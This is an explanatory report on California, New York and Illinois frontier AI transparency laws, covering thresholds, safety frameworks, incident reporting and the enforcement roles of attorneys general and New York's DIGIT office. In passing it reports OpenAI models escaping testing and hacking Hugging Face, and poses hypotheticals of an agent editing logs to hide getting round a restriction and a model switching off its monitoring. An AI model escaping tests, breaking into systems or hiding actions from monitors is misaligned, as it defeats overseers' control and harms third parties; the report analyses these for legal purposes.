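# Enforcement mechanisms for frontier AI transparency and safety-framework laws

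## What do frontier AI transparency laws require of large developers?

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, follow those plans, and report serious incidents to the government. California enacted the first such law in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union imposes comparable duties for the most capable models through its AI Act, a much broader law that also covers uses of AI such as hiring software.

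The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording. California's came first, and the other two read mostly as edits of it. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the result a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models in those states and nationwide.

### Which models and companies the laws cover

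Coverage depends on one numerical threshold for the model and another for the company. The enacted California text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run of that size, so it can owe duties before it has a finished model.

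A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A research laboratory with almost no sales therefore qualifies if its corporate group's combined revenue exceeds that amount, while a start-up that has spent billions on training but sold little does not. New York's legislature first chose a threshold of $100 million in compute costs but later replaced it with California's revenue test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

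Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main civil-penalty clause in each of the three statutes applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that ignores these duties faces no penalty under that clause. The statutes don't cover companies that only use someone else's model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a business that licenses, hosts or builds applications on another company's model is not a frontier developer, even if everything it sells depends on that model.

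Legislators expected these numbers to become outdated. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, says in its guide *California's SB 53* that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general revise the definitions by regulation, but the final bill removed that power.

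### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties refer back to a single term, and its definition is narrow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

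- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk counts as catastrophic under the law only if it meets the requirements for both scale of harm and type of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum guide lists them as if either were enough, which makes the law look broader than it is. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up through many small events. A model that helped thousands of separate fraudsters steal modest sums might cause more than $1 billion in losses without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

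The term also excludes risk from information publicly accessible in similar form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a combination of software to which the frontier model made no material contribution. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. New York and Illinois adopted the same definition and exclusions.

### What a large developer has to do

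The central duty is to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework". The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten topics:

- incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
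- reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report;
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
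- governing the company internally so that people carry out these processes;
- managing the risk from the company's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

None of the ten items requires a particular result. For example, a developer must say how it sets a danger threshold, but no statute says where the threshold should lie or what the developer must do on reaching it. New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A few general sentences might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's. No court has ruled on this yet, since the New York law does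 not take effect until January 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect at the same time as New York's law, but developers do not have to write, publish and follow a framework until 1 January 2028. The delay may matter little in practice, because companies large enough to fall under the Illinois law will usually have published a framework for California already.

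A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the statutes set no standard for the justification. A company can therefore lawfully weaken a commitment if it discloses the change, and the new version may be in effect for up to a month before the public sees it.

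The next duty arises when a model goes out. Before or at the moment of deploying a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, the developer must publish a transparency report. For every frontier developer this covers basic facts:

- the company's website and a way to contact it;
- the release date;
- the languages and output types the model supports;
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

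A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow its framework for that model. It can put all of this in the system card or model card, the technical document developers commonly publish alongside a model. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format.

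The public sees summaries rather than the full record, and developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company therefore need not issue a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, however capable the model is. But a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the developer chooses the alternative schedule and need only communicate it in writing, while New York and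 Illinois require the state's agreement. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, with faster notice where lives are in danger. The statutes recognise four types of incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
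- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only category of reportable incident that can apply when nobody has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and did nothing visible with them, the theft by itself would not be reportable under any of the three laws. This is surprising for laws concerned with catastrophe, since the most useful warnings tend to come before the damage.

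A developer can satisfy the incident-reporting duty in California and New York by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state agency has designated one. A similar provision in Illinois covers the whole Act, but the federal standard must also require comparable independent audits.

In addition to the disclosure duties, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its implementation of its framework or its compliance with it. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The ban extends beyond the documents that the law requires, and on a plain reading it covers blog posts and interviews.

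The California and Illinois acts protect whistleblowers, but New York's amended act has no such section. The protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees, or use a contract to silence them, when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees must rely on their state's general whistleblower law, which these acts leave intact.

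Unlike California, New York and Illinois require large developers to keep a current disclosure statement on file, naming their main owners and contact persons, and to pay their share of the cost of administering the law. A large developer that doesn't meet both requirements may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an annual independent audit, starting in 2028.

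The table compares the state laws with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks from the most capable models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; full duties above $500 million in group revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations; no revenue test |
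| What developers must publish | Safety framework; transparency report at deployment | Safety framework, "in detail"; transparency report at deployment | Safety framework; transparency report with machine-readable summaries; audit summary and redacted audit report | Summary of training content; safety documentation goes mainly to the regulator |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
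| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general, with the state emergency management agency | European Commission, through its AI Office |

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went much further. Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced it in 2024. It would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the attorney general and be able to switch off models under their direct control, and that the attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.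 According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill also required annual outside audits, and developers had to have the safety protocols and shutdown capability in place before training began. Critics called the shutdown rule technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and for applying strict standards to even basic functions of a large model. He nonetheless wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must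 adopt safety protocols, and that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". He wanted a law based on empirical evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

The veto led to an expert body, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose final report in June 2025 strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. Wiener already had a new bill in progress, and Plural Policy's legislative tracker, *SB 53*, shows that the Senate passed it 37–0 in May. In July he rewrote it around the working group's findings and added the duty to publish safety protocols, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. The May vote is therefore weak evidence of support for the final law. The later votes, 59–7 in the Assembly on 12 September and 29–8 in the Senate the next day, are better evidence. Newsom signed the bill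 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53 (California Legislature, 2025). Industry mostly opposed it. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and several other trade associations, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). OpenAI also opposed the bill but changed its position in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports that the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after its own models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

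SB 53 keeps the earlier bill's 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test, so it focuses even more on the biggest companies and leaves Newsom's first objection unresolved. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The main change was to the obligations of companies above the threshold, where disclosure requirements replaced the shutdown capability, the pre-training rules and the audits.

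New York's law narrowed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments, which she signed in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the text with California's and removed the prohibition. Illinois then used the shared template but restored the outside audit, one of the requirements SB 53 had dropped.

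### Holding developers to their own words

New York gave up a prohibition under which a court could have ruled that a model was too dangerous to release, whatever its developer had promised. The states' current laws instead let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable and what to do about it, and require the developer to publish that decision and keep to it.

According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers had already begun publishing frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them were reporting consistently and sufficiently. Making this practice a legal duty meant that legislators did not have to write technical limits that might be obsolete within a year, and it drew on company knowledge that the state lacked. It also partly met Newsom's demand for a law that could keep pace with the technology, since a framework can change much faster than a statute.

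The weakness of this approach is that companies partly decide how strict their own duties are. Two companies with equally capable models can have quite different duties because one has promised more. Precise commitments, such as a named test that a model must pass before release, are also easier to breach than vague ones, which gives cautious legal departments a reason to prefer vague ones. The required topics and the ban on false statements limit how vague a company can be. New York's office may add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, which could tighten the rules further. But these requirements cover only information, and companies still decide the level of safety.

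California's legislature seems to have understood the statute's limits. In its findings, it states an intent to create more transparency and adds that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the statute contains no general duty of care. If a large developer publishes a framework that covers all ten topics, describes it honestly and follows it, the attorney general has no basis to allege a violation of the framework duty, even if every outside expert considers the framework too weak. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks whether or not they have promised to.

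## Who enforces these laws, and why did legislators create new oversight offices?

In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general (the state's chief lawyer) sues developers that break these laws. The states differ over who monitors developers before a case begins. California has no body assigned to do this, New York has set up a permanent oversight office inside its financial regulator, and Illinois involves its emergency management agency.

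### Suing after a breach

California treats a frontier developer much like any company that might mislead its customers. The developer publishes its framework and files its reports, and the state intervenes only if the attorney general suspects a breach. The attorney general's lawyers then investigate and can ask a court for a civil penalty, which is paid to the state and does not require a criminal conviction. Failing to follow a framework is itself a breach, so the lawyers can act before anyone is hurt, but they must first find out about the failure and understand it well enough to prove it.

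A different agency, the California Office of Emergency Services, holds the most relevant information. It coordinates the state's response to earthquakes, wildfires and other disasters. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that developers send their incident reports to this office. The office also receives the confidential summaries of risk from internal use, but it cannot sue, and SB 53 does not require it to judge whether developers are keeping their promises. SB 1047 would have created a separate oversight body, the Board of Frontier Models, which SB 53 left out.

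In Illinois, the attorney general enforces SB 315 and the state emergency management agency helps administer it. Illinois borrowed the disclosure statement from New York's system, along with the charge on developers for the cost of administration. The charge gives Illinois a way to pay for continuing supervision, although the emergency management agency mainly deals with disasters.

### How New York got its office

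New York's new oversight office resulted from negotiations over the RAISE Act in December 2025. Governor Hochul first proposed a text almost identical to California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators then bargained for additions. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's two sponsors, cited the office and its broader authority in arguing that New York had passed the strongest law in the country.

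The statute gives little detail about what kind of body this is. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* defines it as an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, that reports to the department's superintendent and implements the Act. In January 2026 Hochul announced plans for an office with a broader remit, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) reports that she wanted it to be the "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance" and to coordinate state policy on matters such as social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots. DIGIT now implements the RAISE Act too, so supervising frontier developers may have to compete with a lot of other work.

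### What the office does

A large developer's first step is to file a disclosure statement. The statute's section on these statements, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires the company's business names, its main address and New York offices, and three contacts, the first of whom must take inquiries from the government. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company only has to list owners of 50% or more, so one without a majority shareholder may have no owners to list.

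Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list is useful because outsiders otherwise have to guess which companies meet the computing and revenue thresholds.

Large developers also pay for the office. The department divides the cost of administering the law, including indirect costs, among them in "pro rata shares". The disclosure section does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or something else.

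Once the law is in effect, DIGIT will receive reports of critical safety incidents from all frontier developers, and quarterly summaries of internal-use risk from the large ones. It can also ask for more. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows the office to adopt rules to implement the Act and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The section gives three examples:

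- information about what happened after a critical safety incident;
- the sharing of plans and protocols;
- the sending of safety frameworks to the office.

DIGIT gets little from developers by default. Unless it adopts a rule requiring them to send it their frameworks, its staff must read them on the companies' websites, as the public does. A developer that learns more about an incident after reporting it may amend the report but doesn't have to, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. DIGIT could also require these amendments by rule.

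The law firm Alston & Bird describes the department as responsible for setting standards for model safety. That description seems too broad, because the amended Act's rulemaking section mentions only implementation, reporting and publication. Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT could probably make developers disclose whether they can shut a model down, but requiring them to have that ability would probably take a new statute.

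DIGIT also decides, by regulation, which federal standards developers may follow instead of New York's when they report incidents. A developer must tell the office before using one. Morrison Foerster notes that a developer that then fails to meet the federal standard also violates New York's law.

From January 2028, the office must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed and any changes to the Act it recommends. The report goes to the governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of the Senate and Assembly technology committees.

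The report must anonymize and aggregate the incidents, and the New York State Senate's text of the Act also bars it from including information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Because there are only a few large developers and the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, the office may have to leave out nearly all the detail to keep a company anonymous.

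New York separates supervision from prosecution, while the European Commission does both through its AI Office. The table shows how DIGIT and the attorney general divide the work.

| Matter | DIGIT | Attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or false disclosure statement | After notice and a hearing, may charge $1,000 a day | May sue over a failure to file |
| Unpaid share of costs | After notice and a hearing, may charge an amount equal to the sum owed | No separate role in the disclosure section |
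| Incident reports and quarterly summaries | Receives them and may share them with other agencies | May sue over a failure to report an incident |
| False statements, or failure to follow a framework | No penalty power | May sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| New reporting requirements | May adopt them by regulation | No rulemaking role |

The attorney general is therefore responsible for the heavier penalties, but DIGIT receives the regular information and decides whether to pass it on, so the arrangement depends on the two offices working well together. Neither Morrison Foerster nor *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists any power for DIGIT to approve a framework, inspect a developer or stop a release.

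### What New York had in place by December 2026

The state set aside $10.4 million to build computer systems and hire a team, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, but has not said how large the office will eventually be. On 21 September Hochul announced that the office's first full-time employee would be Marc Gilman, its deputy director. Gilman is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Existing department staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* says more full-time staff were due to join in the following weeks and months.

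Registration opened on 10 November, when DIGIT launched an online portal. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state can act against companies that don't register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how.

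The department has also begun to fill in practical details. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says that developers must file each summary of internal-use risk within 30 days of the end of the quarter, unless they agree on a different schedule with the office. If the first quarter covered is January to March 2027, the first summaries will be due by April 30. This deadline is in departmental guidance, which the department can change more easily than a formal regulation. DIGIT's more important powers, such as requiring follow-up reports after an incident, depend on formal rules.

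### Expertise, and whether a financial regulator has it

One argument for a standing office is that its staff can build knowledge that prosecutors lack. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the department's acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, cited its experience writing rules for financial companies' use of AI, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. One objection is that knowing how a bank uses AI is little help to a regulator judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

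Much of the work under the RAISE Act is checking whether a company followed its own written commitments, which financial regulators do every day. Gilman's background in compliance suits this work well. It is less suited to judging whether a safety test was sound, which requires machine-learning researchers, biologists and security specialists.

New York has tried to find some of that knowledge elsewhere. On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review frameworks. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using a publicly supported computing network called Empire AI, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. But Engadget also notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. It therefore can't test unreleased models, even though the quarterly summaries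 cover the risks of using models internally.

The department's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, is the closest precedent for what DIGIT might become. It requires banks, insurers and other companies that operate under the state's financial laws to protect their systems and report serious incidents to the department within 72 hours. Every year, each company's highest-ranking executive and chief information security officer must also sign a statement certifying that the company materially complied, or acknowledging that it did not. The law firm Jones Walker says the department has a reputation for aggressive enforcement in this area.

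The RAISE Act has the 72-hour deadline but no yearly certification. DIGIT might be able to add one through its power over reporting requirements, although a developer could argue that a signed assurance of compliance goes beyond reporting information. A certification would make senior executives ask their staff whether the company had followed its framework. It would also give the attorney general a specific statement to test against the Act's ban on false statements.

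The comparison has limits. Companies under Part 500 generally need the department's permission to do business, so they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. Frontier developers don't need a licence from the department. They must file a disclosure statement, but the disclosure section gives DIGIT no discretion to refuse one on the grounds that it considers the company's safety practices poor.

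### Rules that can change, and duplication across states

A legislature may take years to amend a statute, while an agency can change a rule as it learns. For example, the New York Department of Financial Services says it amended Part 500, its cybersecurity regulation, in November 2023 because its investigations of hundreds of incidents showed that companies could do much more to protect themselves. The Business Council of New York State's *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026) describes DIGIT's purpose partly as devising new approaches.

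DIGIT will probably learn more slowly, because Part 500 covers a whole industry in which attacks are common, while the RAISE Act covers a few developers and mostly counts incidents that have already injured people. A year could easily pass without an incident report, so DIGIT may learn more from the quarterly summaries, provided that developers put enough in them.

The power to change rules also makes it easier for states' requirements to diverge. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. Tech:NYC (2025), a technology industry group, was less critical and welcomed New York's decision to align most of its law with California's. For now, the duplication is mainly administrative. A developer can write one framework for all three states and work to the 72-hour deadline everywhere, but it has to file with several agencies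 and track their different schedules. The burden would grow if DIGIT and another state required different information about the same event.

Duplication also has some value, because another state can still act if one state's agency is short of staff or its attorney general loses interest. But this is a weak argument for making companies fill in three forms when the states could agree on one.

### Continuous information, and the risk of capture

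Prosecutors usually learn about a company when something has gone wrong, whereas an office that receives quarterly filings can notice when a company changes its account of a risk or fails to submit a summary. Assembly Member Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's other sponsor, said that the law prepared the way for "greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action in years to come", according to EIN Presswire. On this view, DIGIT is useful even if it never finds a breach, because it can tell legislators what a better law would need.

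DIGIT looks vulnerable to capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the companies it regulates. The office will deal with the same few companies year after year, depend on them for much of its information, and draw its budget from them. Its staff may also hope to work for them, since few other employers pay as well for knowledge of frontier AI. These ties could affect the office's judgement even if no one acts corruptly.

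New York's law offers some protection, because developers cannot lawfully withhold their fees over a decision they dislike, and the attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor, can sue even if DIGIT would rather not. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether DIGIT is doing its job, because developers' summaries are confidential and the annual report gives only combined figures. The office could help by publishing how many filings arrived late and how often it asked for more information, neither of which would reveal a trade secret.

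### Secure funding, and the cost

Charging developers gives DIGIT funding that grows with its work. The statute lets the department recover all its direct and indirect costs, so taxpayers don't have to pay for supervising some of the world's richest companies. An attorney general, by contrast, has to divide money and lawyers between AI and every other kind of case.

The cost to developers looks small. If the department split the full $10.4 million equally among five companies, each would pay about $2.1 million, or roughly 0.4% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large." Staff time spent on filings would add to this, especially if more states created their own offices. The stronger objection is that the money may not buy enough expertise, since an office that has to compete with AI companies for researchers could spend $10.4 million quickly.

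### How prosecutors are building expertise

New York's attorney general will have technical expertise in her own office, separate from DIGIT's. On 17 November 2026, Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and the state's other AI laws. The unit is part of her office's Economic Justice Division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It will also draft policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office.

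James has chosen Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the division, to lead the unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). James was still hiring lawyers for it in late November. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) says it appears to be the first state enforcement team to focus solely on AI. Frontier models will be only part of its work, which also covers companion chatbots, synthetic performers in advertisements, intimate imagery and data security.

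The attorney general's office knows the RAISE Act well. It directly supported the drafting, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*, and in September it asked AI workers to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) shows that the RAISE Act's duties add to those in existing law and leave existing remedies intact. If a developer's conduct falls outside the Act's narrow definitions, the attorney general may still have a case under data-security or consumer protection law. DIGIT doesn't have that option because its powers under the Act cover only the Act itself.

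California's attorney general also has an AI programme, and has sued OpenAI. The programme can give the office's lawyers more technical knowledge, but SB 53 does not give them New York's register of developers, a fee to fund the work or the power to write new reporting rules, so their expertise will be most useful once they have a company to investigate.

Specialist units may also not last. Thirteen new state attorneys general take office in January 2027, according to Legal 500, and each can set different priorities. James created the ASSET Unit on her own authority, so a successor could shrink it or give it other work. New York's legislature, however, created the oversight office in the RAISE Act, so a governor could leave it short of staff but could not abolish it without a change in the law.

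## How does the state learn that a developer has broken the law?

Anyone can spot a missing safety framework by checking the company's website. The evidence of most other breaches is inside the company. Suppose a company promises in its framework that, before staff use each new model widely, a team will test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Only internal test records and messages will show whether the team ran the test and what managers did with the result.

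None of the three state laws provides for routine government inspections of a developer's offices or computers. States therefore depend mostly on developers reporting on themselves, employees speaking up and outsiders noticing problems, although Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to produce safety and accountability.

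### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three states use the same four categories of reportable incident, and what a developer can keep to itself depends on their exact wording. That wording first appeared in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which counts theft of model weights or tampering with them only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Loss of control, which the statutes do not define, also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The catastrophic-risk category covers only harm "resulting from the materialization" of a catastrophic risk. A model's deception of its developer counts even if no one is injured, but only if it happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

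Law firms' summaries of SB 53 differ on whether property damage counts, probably because the law defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition that triggers reporting, in the Business and Professions Code, limits the weights category to death or bodily injury, so a theft of weights that causes only financial loss is not reportable under that category. The Labor Code definition, which applies to the whistleblower protections, adds "damage to, or loss of, property". National Law Review's summary of the reporting duty correctly uses the first definition. Property damage can still make an incident reportable under the catastrophic-risk category, since a catastrophic risk includes a risk of more than $1 billion in property damage.

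It isn't clear how much harm the catastrophic-risk category requires, and no court has settled the question. If a model helped someone release a pathogen that could have killed hundreds but injured three people, the developer could argue that no catastrophe occurred. The state could answer that the provision requires only "harm" and sets no minimum.

The deception category depends heavily on the developer's own judgement. If a coding agent working inside a company edits a log to hide that it got round a restriction, the company has to decide whether this was deception or a malfunction, and whether it showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. If it decides the behaviour doesn't qualify, it files nothing, and the state has no routine way of learning that the question arose. Breaking into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did with Hugging Face's, is not on the list by itself.

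An incident report may also provide little evidence of whether the developer broke the law. California's reporting form must cover the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use of the model was involved. It doesn't have to include a question about whether the developer followed its framework. A serious incident could happen even if the developer followed its framework fully, and violations could occur without causing one. In its findings, California's legislature presents incident reporting mainly as a way to warn authorities about emerging dangers, and the form's contents suit that purpose better than detecting violations.

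### Deadlines, and what starts the clock

The states differ on how long a developer has to report and on what it must know before the time starts to run.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
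| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |

When the reporting period starts can matter more than how many days it lasts. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so a company could say that it discovered an incident only when its investigation had confirmed every part of the definition. Suppose engineers find signs in the logs on 1 March that a model switched off its own monitoring, and reviewers conclude on 20 March that the model deceived the company. If the logs alone support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, the report is due in Illinois by 4 March. In California, a company that treats 20 March as the date of discovery has until 4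 April.

New York's wording is less clear than Illinois's because it joins two starting points for the reporting period with "or". A developer with strong evidence of an incident might argue that it can still wait for its own formal determination. The better reading is probably that the period starts with whichever event comes first, since the reasonable-belief test would otherwise have no effect. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* supports this reading by describing a duty to report any time developers reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

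The 24-hour warning is meant for responding to the danger, so it goes to whichever authority can do that, such as the police. That authority may not be the agency that receives AI incident reports.

Fast reporting does little for enforcement unless the report reaches the officials who can sue. In Illinois, the attorney general receives reports directly. The New York office that receives them must consider passing them to the attorney general but can decide not to. California's Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with "appropriate state agencies", but SB 53 doesn't require it to tell the attorney general.

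The option to follow a federal reporting standard could create another gap. New York requires a developer that uses this option to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, so if California designated a federal standard, a developer could comply by reporting only to the federal government.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk are meant to give the state some view of a model before its release, when no transparency report is due. But the statutes set almost no requirements for what a summary must contain. It has to cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", but no provision requires it to name the models, describe the tests or attach the results. Because the requirement is to summarize "any" assessment, a developer that made none during the quarter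 seems to have nothing to send.

A missing summary could still be a useful clue. Every framework must describe how the company assesses risk from internal use, so an official who compares the framework with the summaries received might notice that promised assessments are not happening. A dishonest summary would itself be a violation, because the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to public statements. But an official has nothing to check a well-written summary against.

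The comparison is hardest in California, where the attorney general may never see the summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the summaries to personnel with "a specific need to know the information", and the clause that lets it share incident reports with other agencies doesn't mention them. The attorney general's lawyers might qualify, but SB 53 doesn't specify this. The New York State Senate's text lets DIGIT share the summaries and directs it to consider sending them to the attorney general. Illinois's confidentiality rule names both the attorney general and the emergency management agency, which suggests that both can see the summaries.

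### Whistleblowers

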